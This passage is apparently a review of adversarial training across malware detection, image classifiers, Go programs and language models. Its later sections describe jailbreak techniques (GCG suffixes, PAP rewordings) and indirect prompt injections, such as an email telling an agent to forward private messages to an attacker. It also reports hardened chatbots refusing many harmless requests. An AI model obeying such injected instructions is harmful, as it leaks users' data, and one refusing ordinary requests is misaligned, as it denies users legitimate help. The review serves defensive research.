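Using many machines shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total amount of computing. Lucas and colleagues later estimated that the best detector from 2023, trained on all three attacks, needed about 15 million CPU-seconds, or about 174 days on a single CPU.

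Testing a finished detector is expensive too. The standard test attacks 100 files five times each, using IPR once and Disp and Kreuk at three size limits. At the speeds in the table, this takes

$$500\times(908+3\times487+3\times5)\approx1.2\text{ million seconds},$$

or about 14 days of computing. The 2024 paper puts the average for the earlier detectors at about 17 days.

### Weaker attacks and shorter training

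A defender can save time by stopping each training attack early. The table shows the effect on detectors that Lucas and colleagues trained on Disp. The computing time for a full pass is the time per example multiplied by 220,000. The last column gives the share of unmodified malware caught at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Iterations per training example | Seconds per example | Computing time for one pass | Disp success after training | Unmodified malware caught |
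|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 71 days | 30% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 45 | 115 days | 16% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 63 | 160 days | 13% | 94.8% |
| 10 | 101 | 257 days | 9% | 94.6% |

Before adversarial training, the Disp attack succeeded 90% of the time and the detector caught 96.1% of unmodified malware. Going from one iteration to three added 44 days of computing and nearly halved the attack's remaining success rate. Going from five to ten added 97 days and lowered the rate by only four percentage points. The number of iterations made almost no difference to how much unmodified malware the detector caught.

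After 10,000 batches of training, less than a fifth of a full pass, the detectors had already gained most of their resistance to Disp. But they caught only 89.8% of unmodified malware on average, compared with 94.8% after the full pass, because they lost accuracy early in training and recovered much of it later. A short run can therefore show whether a training attack is worth using, but a detector meant for real use needs longer training.

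Random edits can take longer to generate than gradient-guided ones. With five iterations, a random IPR example took 478 seconds to generate, compared with 132 seconds for a guided one after the software fixes. Training on 25,000 batches containing random IPR examples left IPR's success rate unchanged at 26%.

GreedyBlock-training saves more time because it doesn't have to keep the training files working, so it doesn't need to analyse their code. The best detector trained this way took 929,000 seconds, or about 11 days, and was more robust than the best earlier one. The abstract of the 2024 paper reports an average saving of 91%, which excludes two quick but less effective methods. The published times imply that training this detector took 91% less time than training on Disp, 94% less than training on all three attacks and 97% less than training on IPR.

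These savings depend on the detector. For AvastNet, another neural network that reads raw bytes, the best GreedyBlock model took 3.2 million seconds to train, 47% less than training on Disp and 77% less than training on IPR.

Lucas and colleagues also timed the two approaches slightly differently. For the earlier detectors, they added up the time that individual workers spent generating attacks but left out the time spent updating the network, which favours those detectors in the comparison. For GreedyBlock, they measured the elapsed time of the whole training process, which understates the computing involved if the process used several processor cores at once.

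The 11 days also exclude the search for good settings. The researchers tried 125 combinations and saved a detector after each of three passes, then chose from the resulting 375. Individual training times ranged from under 100,000 seconds to over a million, so the search probably used more computing than the best earlier detector, which took 15 million seconds. An average of 120,000 seconds per run would match that figure. A defender who reuses the published settings can avoid much of this search.

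### Predicting which detectors are robust

Attacking all 375 detectors took several months, so Lucas and colleagues looked for quick measurements that could predict the results. They used gradients and related methods to measure how strongly each detector's score depends on individual bytes. They also recorded each detector's performance on ordinary files and its resistance to Kreuk, the quickest attack. They then fitted a linear regression to detectors they had already attacked in full, and used it to predict robustness from these measurements.

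The table compares several ways of using the predictions. Each almost always found a detector as robust as the best of the 375.

| Procedure | Training passes | Detectors attacked in full |
|---|---|---|
| Attack every detector | 375 | 375 |
| Fit the predictor to 81 detectors, then attack the most promising tenth of the rest | 375 | 110 |
| Discard inaccurate detectors, fit the predictor to a fifth of those left, then attack the most promising tenth of the others | 375 | 69 |
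| Fit the predictor to detectors from 27 combinations of settings, then stop training at least half of the others after each of the first two passes | 219 | 50 |

After fitting to 81 detectors, the predictor's estimates for the rest had a correlation of 0.92 with their measured robustness. Some of this agreement is built in, because the Kreuk attack's success rate is both an input to the predictor and part of the robustness measure. But the method also predicted the IPR attack's success rate, which was not an input, with a correlation of 0.96.

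The predictions were much less useful for choosing between good detectors. In the procedure that stopped training early, the correlation was 0.86 after the first pass, 0.64 after the second and 0.06 for the 12 detectors that completed all three. Correlations tend to fall when the remaining candidates are similar, so the drop doesn't mean that the measurements had stopped working. A defender can use the measurements to discard weak detectors, but still has to attack the remaining ones to choose between them.

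### Rising costs as the detector hardens

A hardened detector is more difficult to fool, so each new adversarial example takes longer to find. Lucas and colleagues noticed that even GreedyBlock often slowed down as a detector became more robust.

REPLICANT's training schedule shows how quickly the cost can grow. Count the training of one attack policy in the first round as one unit. Fifteen identical rounds would cost 15 units. McFadden and colleagues instead doubled the amount of policy training every five rounds, which costs

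$$5\times1+5\times2+5\times4=35\text{ units}.$$

The table compares the two schedules by the number of new evasions they produced.

| Rounds | Constant schedule: units | Constant schedule: new evasions | Doubling schedule: units | Doubling schedule: new evasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 5 | 40,573 | 5 | 40,166 |
| 6–10 | 5 | 1,721 | 10 | 5,645 |
| 11–15 | 5 | 370 | 20 | 6,644 |

On the doubling schedule, the attack found about 8,000 new evasions per unit of policy training in the first five rounds and about 330 in the last five, so each evasion took roughly 24 times as much training by the end. Another five rounds would take 40 units, more than the first 15 rounds combined.

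The longer searches were still more efficient than repeating short ones. The constant schedule produced only 74 evasions per unit in the last five rounds. However, McFadden and colleagues compared the schedules by the number of evasions found, not by how well the resulting detectors resisted attack. The extra 20 units produced about 10,000 more evasions, but it is unclear how much protection those added.

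### Accuracy on unmodified inputs

Adversarial training can also make a detector less accurate on ordinary inputs, though the loss varies greatly between studies. In AutoRobust, the binary classifier's accuracy rose from 99.0% to 99.1%, and the multiclass classifier's stayed at 98.8%.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues suggest that the rise came from 15 extra rounds of training, and that adversarial examples may also have helped prevent overfitting. The classifier trained on gradient-based examples improved by the same amount, which fits the first explanation. Training another copy for 15 more rounds on only ordinary reports would have tested that explanation directly.

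Tong and colleagues also found little loss of accuracy after retraining PDF detectors with EvadeML. MalConv lost more. Training it on all three byte-level attacks raised the share of unmodified malware it missed from 3.9% to 8.8%.

Android detectors hardened with REPLICANT lost the most on average. The table gives their F1 scores on unmodified apps in the first month after training and over a test period of up to three years. The longer-term score is roughly an average over the months.

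| Detector | First month: original | First month: hardened | Up to three years: original | Up to three years: hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 81.7 | 73.7 | 25.8 | 25.0 |
| SecSVM | 78.7 | 60.8 | 24.7 | 32.2 |
| Random forest | 83.3 | 81.8 | 23.5 | 31.8 |
| DeepDrebin | 79.4 | 80.1 | 24.7 | 29.0 |
| RAMDA | 80.9 | 79.6 | 23.9 | 28.5 |
| HCC | 82.3 | 81.7 | 28.6 | 26.3 |
| DRMD | 76.8 | 65.9 | 36.0 | 33.8 |
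| Mean | 80.4 | 74.8 | 26.7 | 29.5 |

The linear SVM, SecSVM and DRMD account for over 90% of the total first-month loss. The other four detectors lost at most 1.5 points, and DeepDrebin improved slightly. The two linear detectors may have lost performance because they have only one weight per feature, but this doesn't explain DRMD's loss, since DRMD is a neural network.

Training on APG's examples reduced accuracy less, with a mean first-month score of 77.3, but gave much less protection. Over the longer period, detectors hardened with REPLICANT did slightly better than the originals on average. McFadden and colleagues suggest that the disguised apps helped most detectors recognise later malware. Even so, a score of 29.5 is too low for practical use.

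Part of the difference between AutoRobust and REPLICANT comes from the data. AutoRobust's malware came from only three families, while the Android apps were far more varied, and McFadden and colleagues tested their detectors on apps published after the training period. A detector that has difficulty separating malware from benign apps can lose fewer useful features before its accuracy suffers.

The studies also use different performance measures and proportions of malware, so the same deterioration can look negligible in one study and serious in the other. About two-thirds of AutoRobust's programs were malicious, compared with a tenth of the Android apps. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware and its false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 3%. With AutoRobust's proportions, accuracy falls from 96.3% to 95.7%. With the Android proportions, the F1 score falls from 93.1 to 85.6, because false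 alarms from the many benign apps make up a larger share of all alarms.

AutoRobust's accuracy is also weak evidence of how it performs at very low false-alarm rates. If the test data had the same proportions as the full dataset, a classifier with 99.1% accuracy could have a false-alarm rate as high as 2.7%, while Lucas and colleagues allowed 0.1%. At that limit, AutoRobust might have shown a loss that doesn't appear in its overall accuracy.

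### Three years of monthly updates

Detectors lose accuracy as software changes, whether or not anyone hardens them. The Android detectors trained on 2021 data missed nearly two-thirds of unmodified malware from 2022, 86.6% from 2023 and 95.0% from 2024. The usual remedy is active learning, in which the defender regularly selects new apps the detector is unsure about, obtains their correct labels and retrains the detector on them.

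McFadden and colleagues updated detectors every month with 400 selected apps. They also tested a version called robust active learning, which adds one round of REPLICANT's attack to each update. The attack disguises malware collected that month, and the successfully disguised samples are added to the new training data. The table gives averages over the test period.

| Method | F1 on unmodified apps | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
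|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening or updates | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates only | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening only | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening, then ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardening, then updates with new adversarial examples | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary updates greatly improved the hardened detectors' F1 score but raised the white-box attack's success rate from 0.1% to 19.4%, probably because the new training data contained no disguised apps. In such data, a feature that an attacker can easily add may still be a good sign that an app is benign, so the detector starts to rely on it again.

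Adding new adversarial examples prevented most of this damage. White-box attack success stayed at 0.6%, and the F1 score was only 0.8 points below that of detectors that were updated but not hardened. Over this period, failing to update a detector harmed its ordinary performance far more than hardening it did.

The attackers in this test kept their original policies, however, so the 0.6% success rate shows only that the detectors still resisted old strategies. An attacker who trained a new policy against the latest detectors would probably do better, as newly trained attackers did against detectors that had been hardened but not updated.

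Over three years of updates, a defender would also have to label 14,400 apps and run 36 further rounds of attack, more than twice the 15 used for the initial hardening. If the attack needs longer training as the detector improves, later updates will take more computing time than early ones.

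## The same method for images, Go and language models

Attackers outside malware detection are also limited in the changes they can make. Researchers have trained image classifiers, Go programs and language models on attacks that respect those limits. Each case has an equivalent of the malware's label that stays the same however the attacker changes the input.

| Domain | What the attacker may change | What stays the same |
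|---|---|---|
| Road signs and faces | A small area of the object | What the object is |
| Go | Their own moves, within the rules | The rules that decide who has won |
| Requests to a chatbot | The wording | The harmful thing the attacker is asking for |
| Agents that read email and web pages | Text from third parties | The user's task |

### Stickers on road signs

The usual image attack changes every pixel slightly. Someone tampering with a stop sign can't control each pixel a car's camera records, but they can put stickers in colours as extreme as they like on the sign. A few stickers look like ordinary vandalism, but a poster over the whole sign would arouse suspicion, so the attacker has to leave most of it uncovered.

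Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, studied this attack and two others, one using printed glasses frames to fool face recognition and one using a patterned patch that works on any object. They simulated all three on digital images and ignored practical problems such as inaccurate printing and changes in viewing angle, so their attacker is somewhat stronger than a real one.

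For training, they replaced all three with a single simpler attack. The attacker places one rectangle of fixed size anywhere on the image and fills it with a pattern. The rectangle covers about 5% of a road-sign image or 10% of a face. The inner maximum becomes

$$\max_{M}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+M\odot\delta,\,y),$$

where M is 1 for pixels inside the rectangle and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The limit ε is half the full range of pixel values, far more than an attack on the whole image could use without being noticeable.

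The search slides a plain grey rectangle over the image and keeps the position with the highest loss. Only then does it run projected gradient descent on the pixels inside, because optimising a pattern for every position would be slow. On a face, the search tests about 2,000 positions, even though it considers only every fifth pixel in each direction. A quicker version computes the gradient once and tests only the 30 positions where the loss is most sensitive to changes.

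The table shows how well different classifiers recognised 40 stop signs after 1,000 steps of the sticker attack. The last column gives their accuracy on unmodified road signs of all kinds.

| Training | Stop signs recognised under attack | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.0% | 98.7% |
| Small changes to every pixel | 42.5% | 97.0% |
| Randomised smoothing | 62.5% | 98.2% |
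| Rectangles, quick search | 84.0% | 95.8% |
| Rectangles, full search | 90.5% | 92.5% |

The ordinary classifier and both rectangle-trained ones recognised every stop sign before the attack, so training with the full search cut the attack success rate from 75% to 9.5%. Training on small pixel changes prepared the classifier for a different attack, in which every pixel can change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Against that attack, the classifier trained this way was 86.8% accurate, compared with 24.7% for the ordinary classifier.

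The rectangle isn't an exact copy of any real attack, since glasses frames aren't rectangular and the stop-sign attack uses several small stickers. Training on it still protected face recognition from the glasses much better than the other methods did. As with the byte blocks in GreedyBlock-training, the examples only had to resemble the real attack by concentrating large changes in a small area.

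The protection weakens when patches are much larger than those used in training. Wu and colleagues trained a face classifier on rectangles covering 10% of the image, then attacked it with patches of different sizes. It was 97.8% accurate against patches covering 10% of the image and 81.2% at 20%, but only 24.2% at 25%. Training on small pixel changes instead lowered accuracy against patches covering 5% of the image, from 80.7% to 48.3%.

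A rectangle can also hide the evidence for the correct label, for example by covering the digits on a speed-limit sign. Wu and colleagues note that rectangles over the eyes and upper lip also made faces harder for people to recognise. Training on such images could explain some of the accuracy lost on unmodified signs, because the classifier has to give a confident answer even when the part that distinguishes the sign is covered.

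### Legal moves in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. An attacker can play only legal moves, so the defender knows the whole capability set in advance. Legal moves always lead to valid positions and the rules determine the winner, so there are no broken examples or wrong labels. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studies Go partly because the narrow choice of moves favours the defender.

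Tseng and colleagues worked with KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. How much it searches, measured in "visits" per move, affects how well it plays, and they put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

An earlier attacking program by Wang and colleagues beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, although human amateurs can beat the attacker. The attacker sets up a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring. KataGo misjudges the safety of the ring, and the attacker captures the ring. A human player would capture the small group first.

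The attacking program learns by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It can run the network on any position to predict KataGo's reply, but it has no access to the network's weights.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues tested the retrained KataGo with new attackers. They also ran their own version of retraining in rounds, using games instead of disguised programs. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo.

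The table gives the share of games won by ring-building attackers, each trained against the version of KataGo it faced.

| Version of KataGo | Attacker's wins, 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins, more visits |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before adversarial training | 97% | 72% (ten million visits) |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) |
| May 2024, trained on more ring positions | 75% | 56% (65,536 visits) |
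| After nine rounds against attackers | 59% | 42% (65,536 visits) |

During the nine rounds, KataGo, using 256 visits, quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against each attacker it trained on. The final version also beat all the earlier attackers, much as the hardened malware detectors resisted old attack policies.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that had never played the intermediate versions. At 512 visits, the first beat the final version in 81% of games after using about 5% as much computing as KataGo's own training, and the second beat it in 91% after using about 9%. The first won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, so the adversarial training made KataGo harder to beat when it had more time to search.

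The defender knew every legal move, so missing transformations can't explain these failures. The new attackers still built rings, but varied their size, their position and the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues say these differences are subtle to a human and make the attack no harder to stop. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule.

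One new attacker exploited a completely different weakness. It beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting that version to give away two stones where the rules then forbade the natural recapture.

Nine rounds may have been too few. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them, so each round added only one new attacker, whereas a round of malware retraining can generate thousands of different disguises. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for attacks that take less computing to find, which would let a defender train against many more opponents.

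The hardened program also became weaker at ordinary Go. It lost 66% of its games against the 2022 version it started from, with 4,096 visits each. Perfect play would be good against every opponent, so this trade-off must come from the network or the way it was trained, not from the game itself.

Changing the type of network hasn't solved the problem either. KataGo's network processes the board through local patterns, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. A new attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests ResTNet, which combines the two designs. According to Tseng and colleagues, ResTNet is more robust on a set of ring positions than a similar network without transformer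 layers, but is still vulnerable.

### Rewording a request and altering its embeddings

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding and computes its answer from these embeddings. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making weapons. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a chatbot to answer such a request, often by rewording it. The reworded request is still harmful, so the correct response is still a refusal.

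A classifier needs only the correct label, but a chatbot can give a harmful answer in countless ways. The training loss in *MixAT* (2025) therefore has three parts:

$$\log P_\theta(\text{harmful answer}\mid x')-\log P_\theta(\text{safe answer}\mid x')-\log P_\theta(\text{good answer}\mid\text{ordinary request}).$$

Minimising it makes the harmful answer to the attacked request x′ less likely and a safe answer more likely. The last term keeps the model useful for ordinary requests.

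The attacker can search for x′ among actual texts. One attack, PAP, rewrites the request using one of 40 strategies. Another, GCG, adds a string of tokens to the end of the request and repeatedly changes them to make a harmful answer more likely. Each GCG attack takes many steps, and R2D2, an earlier method that trained on such suffixes, needed more than 100 hours of GPU time for a model with seven billion parameters.

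The alternative is to alter the text's embeddings instead of the text itself. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains that this is quicker because embeddings vary continuously, so projected gradient descent can find a harmful change directly. But the altered embeddings generally don't correspond to any tokens, so no user could type them. This is the inverse mapping problem again, with embeddings in place of feature vectors. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes methods that go further and alter the numbers in the model's inner layers.

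MixAT combines the two kinds of attack. It starts from a PAP rewording and then alters the embeddings of the reworded text, so that the search covers

$$\{x'+\delta:\;x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\;\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\},$$

where R(x) is the set of rewordings of the request x, and x′ + δ stands for the altered embeddings of x′. By default, half the training batches start from rewordings and the other half from the original requests.

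The table compares training methods on Zephyr-7B, an open model. "Any attack" is the share of 40 harmful requests that got a harmful answer when asked plainly or with at least one of six attacks. The next column gives the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered. These requests are designed to catch models that refuse too much.

| Training attack | PAP success | GCG success | Any attack | Harmless requests answered | Estimated cost |
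|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% | – |
| Text: GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 65.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| Text: PAP rewordings | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
| Embeddings only | 25.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 0.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

Training on one kind of real-text attack protected well against that attack but much less against the other. Training on altered embeddings, which nobody can type, gave some protection against both. Combining altered embeddings with rewordings worked far better than using either alone. This supports the earlier finding from malware and botnets that covering the directions of real attacks matters more than whether each example is valid.

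Training on embedding attacks also doesn't always take less compute than training on text attacks. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) describes embedding attacks as orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier text-based training. In the table, they take about a tenth as much compute as GCG training but twice as much as training on rewordings (PAP). Text attacks take a lot of compute when they need a long search, and PAP doesn't need one.

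MixAT used little compute partly because it ran for only 300 steps, while embedding-only training ran for 760. Each MixAT step took longer, at about 48 seconds compared with 32 on the same type of hardware.

Each of the 40 test requests counts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences between methods mean little, but the gap between 15% and 67.5% is much too large to dismiss. The paper's text gives MixAT's "any attack" rate as 12.5%, but the table gives 15%, a difference of one request.

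The improvement came with many more refusals of harmless requests, the chatbot equivalent of false alarms. On Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, MixAT reduced the "any attack" rate from 100% to 7.5%, but it also reduced the share of harmless requests answered from 98.8% to 47.2%. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests barely changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

The training attacks also have to be generated against the current model as it changes. When the researchers generated them all against the original model instead, the "any attack" rate doubled from 12.5% to 25% for Zephyr-7B and rose from 25% to 52.5% for Llama3-8B.

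Some evidence suggests that training on short attacks can prepare a model for longer ones. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical and experimental work by Fu and colleagues on attacks that add a suffix. They found that training on short suffixes can protect against suffixes whose length grows with the square of the training length. If this holds widely, a defender could save time by searching for short suffixes, though this wouldn't help against an attacker who rewords the whole request.

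### Instructions hidden in emails and web pages

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read and send email. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read while working for someone else. A user might ask for a summary of new emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward private messages to the attacker.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind trained its Gemini models against this attack. The attacker controls only the text that the agent retrieves. They can't change the user's request u and don't know the private data d in advance, so they look for a text t that works in many situations:

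$$\max_t\;\mathbb{E}_{u,d}\big[\text{success}(u,d,t)\big].$$

Success is 1 if the agent makes a working tool call that sends the private data to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. A program can check this exactly.

The user's task stays the same throughout. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, turn this into a definition of the correct response:

$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot\mid\text{text with injection})=\pi_{\text{original}}(\cdot\mid\text{text without injection}).$$

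Here π is the model's probability distribution over answers. An ideal model would respond to the attacked text as the original model responds to the clean text. The defender has the clean text because they added the injection themselves.

#### Gemini

To build their training data, Shi and colleagues first wrote many realistic conversations involving different tools and kinds of private information. They then used automated attacks to find injections that worked, and generated thousands more from these. To get correct responses, they added a warning to the prompt and kept only responses that carried out the user's request and ignored the injection. They trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and also used reinforcement learning.

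For the final test, they searched for new injections against Gemini 2.5. The table shows how often three attacks obtained a passport number. TAP and Actor Critic write natural-sounding text, while Beam Search produces strings of random tokens. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
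|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fall is 47 percentage points, but the results vary widely between attacks. Training almost eliminated the random-looking attacks, while TAP remained nearly as successful as before with the unfamiliar tool. The comparison also reflects other differences between the two models, not just the training. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it more susceptible to natural-language attacks, because a model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following malicious ones.

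A test with old injections would have made Gemini 2.5 look much more robust. Injections designed for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Even the new tests used the same three search methods as the training, so they provide little evidence of how well the model would resist injections found by a different search.

Training worked better when combined with a simple warning, placed after the retrieved text, not to reveal private information. In the calendar test with the warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from the warning. The drawback is that users sometimes want an agent to share private information.

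#### OpenAI's automated attackers

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes similar training for an agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. Before choosing a final injection, the attacker can test drafts in a simulator, which returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise them. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's reasoning.

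OpenAI then trained the agent on injections found by its best attacker, giving priority to those that still worked, and released the updated model to Atlas users. The post is evidence that a developer uses the method in a product, but it gives no success rates from before or after training, so readers can't judge from it how well the method works. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

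OpenAI's GPT-Red (2026) is an attacker trained at the same time as a group of defending models. Each training scenario specified what the attacker could control, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page or the body of an email. GPT-Red earned a reward for a successful attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. If they didn't have to complete the task, a defender could do well by refusing to read anything.

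In a test on GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate training data for GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI says that the training did not affect normal capabilities and that it checked for excessive refusals.

The 0.05% is impressive, but it doesn't measure resistance to a new attacker, because GPT-Red finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks. GPT-Red can still adapt its wording to the model's replies, which makes it a harder test than a fixed list of injections, but it can't learn a new overall strategy.

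The figure also covers direct injections, which normally means malicious text from the user. For indirect attacks through browsers and developer tools, OpenAI reports accuracy above 97% on several of its benchmarks, so the failure rate on those could be almost 3%.

#### Training an open model against stronger attacks

Chen and colleagues applied adversarial training to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. During training, another language model repeatedly rewrites each injection in response to Qwen's answers, and Qwen trains on the strongest of 240 attempts. This search is slow because Qwen must generate a response to every attempt and a third model must judge it. To save time, they attack all the examples in a batch at once.

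They also changed the loss. The best earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, trained the model to prefer an answer to the user's task, y₊, over an answer to the injected instruction, y₋. To preserve its other abilities, the loss discouraged the model from moving too far from the original model's behaviour on the same injected text. But the original model often obeys injections, so this partly preserved the weakness. The new loss uses the original model's behaviour on clean text instead:

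$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{original}}(y_+\mid x_{\text{clean}})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{original}}(y_-\mid x_{\text{clean}})}\right).$$

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss depends on the original model. The loss falls as y₊ becomes more likely and y₋ less likely. Compared with the earlier loss, it gives more weight to examples where the injection changed the original model's preference from y₊ to y₋.

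In a test with realistic agent tasks, an attacker with up to 800 attempts per task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against the new model and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The strongest of three advanced attacks not used in training succeeded 13.3% of the time against the new model and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. The new model showed no noticeable loss of performance on nine tests of ordinary abilities.

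Adversarial training accounts for only part of this improvement. Training on stronger attacks reduced attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the attack, and the new loss reduced them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already reported gains from adversarial training against prompt injection, so Chen and colleagues go too far in writing that nobody had previously reported success with it. Still, their results are the clearest evidence that the protection can extend to attacks that use a different search method from those used in training.

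Generating the attacks takes a lot of computation, so Chen and colleagues released their training data. Injection attacks succeeded 2.5 to 22.5 times less often against other models trained on this data than against those models without it. MixAT's experiment with old attacks suggests that a defender who relies only on ready-made examples may still miss weaknesses specific to their own model.

### Where the comparison with malware breaks down

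A malware defender can write down a capability set and be reasonably sure that each change in it keeps the program working. With text, an attacker can write any sentence, so requiring attacks to be realisable rules out almost nothing. The attacker can invent a new story, change language or spread an instruction over several paragraphs. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody can list all possible attacks, and that protection against unknown ones is therefore impossible to quantify.

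Real attacks have also moved away from obvious commands. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective ones increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with false but believable claims. A model can learn to ignore text that tells it to disregard its instructions, but it's much harder to learn which of two plausible business emails is false.

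It is also hard to check that a reworded request still means the same thing. A defender can run a modified program and compare its behaviour with the original's, but there is no equivalent test for a reworded request, so people or other language models have to judge its meaning, and both make mistakes. If a rewording makes a harmful question harmless and the defender still trains the model to refuse it, the model learns to refuse a legitimate request.

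Prompt injection avoids part of this problem, because a program can check whether private data reached the attacker. But it is harder to measure how close a failed attack came to succeeding. Shi and colleagues found that the agent often sent an email with the word "PLACEHOLDER" in place of the private data. It was unclear whether such an attempt was close to success and worth developing, which made the search harder to guide.

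The correct response may also depend on things outside the text. Malware is malicious whoever sends it, but an instruction in an email may be an attack or something the user wants the agent to follow, such as steps in a colleague's message that the user has asked it to carry out. Chen and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the trusted text is already identified and that the agent should never follow instructions in the rest. Their results don't cover tasks where the agent has to work out which instructions to follow.

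Malware has conserved features, but the text of a prompt injection may have none, since an attacker can express the same instruction in endless ways. The attacker still needs the agent to take a harmful action, such as sending the data or making the payment. A defender can therefore add controls outside the model that restrict what an agent may do after reading untrusted text, however persuasive the text is. Shi and colleagues recommend combining such controls with adversarial training.
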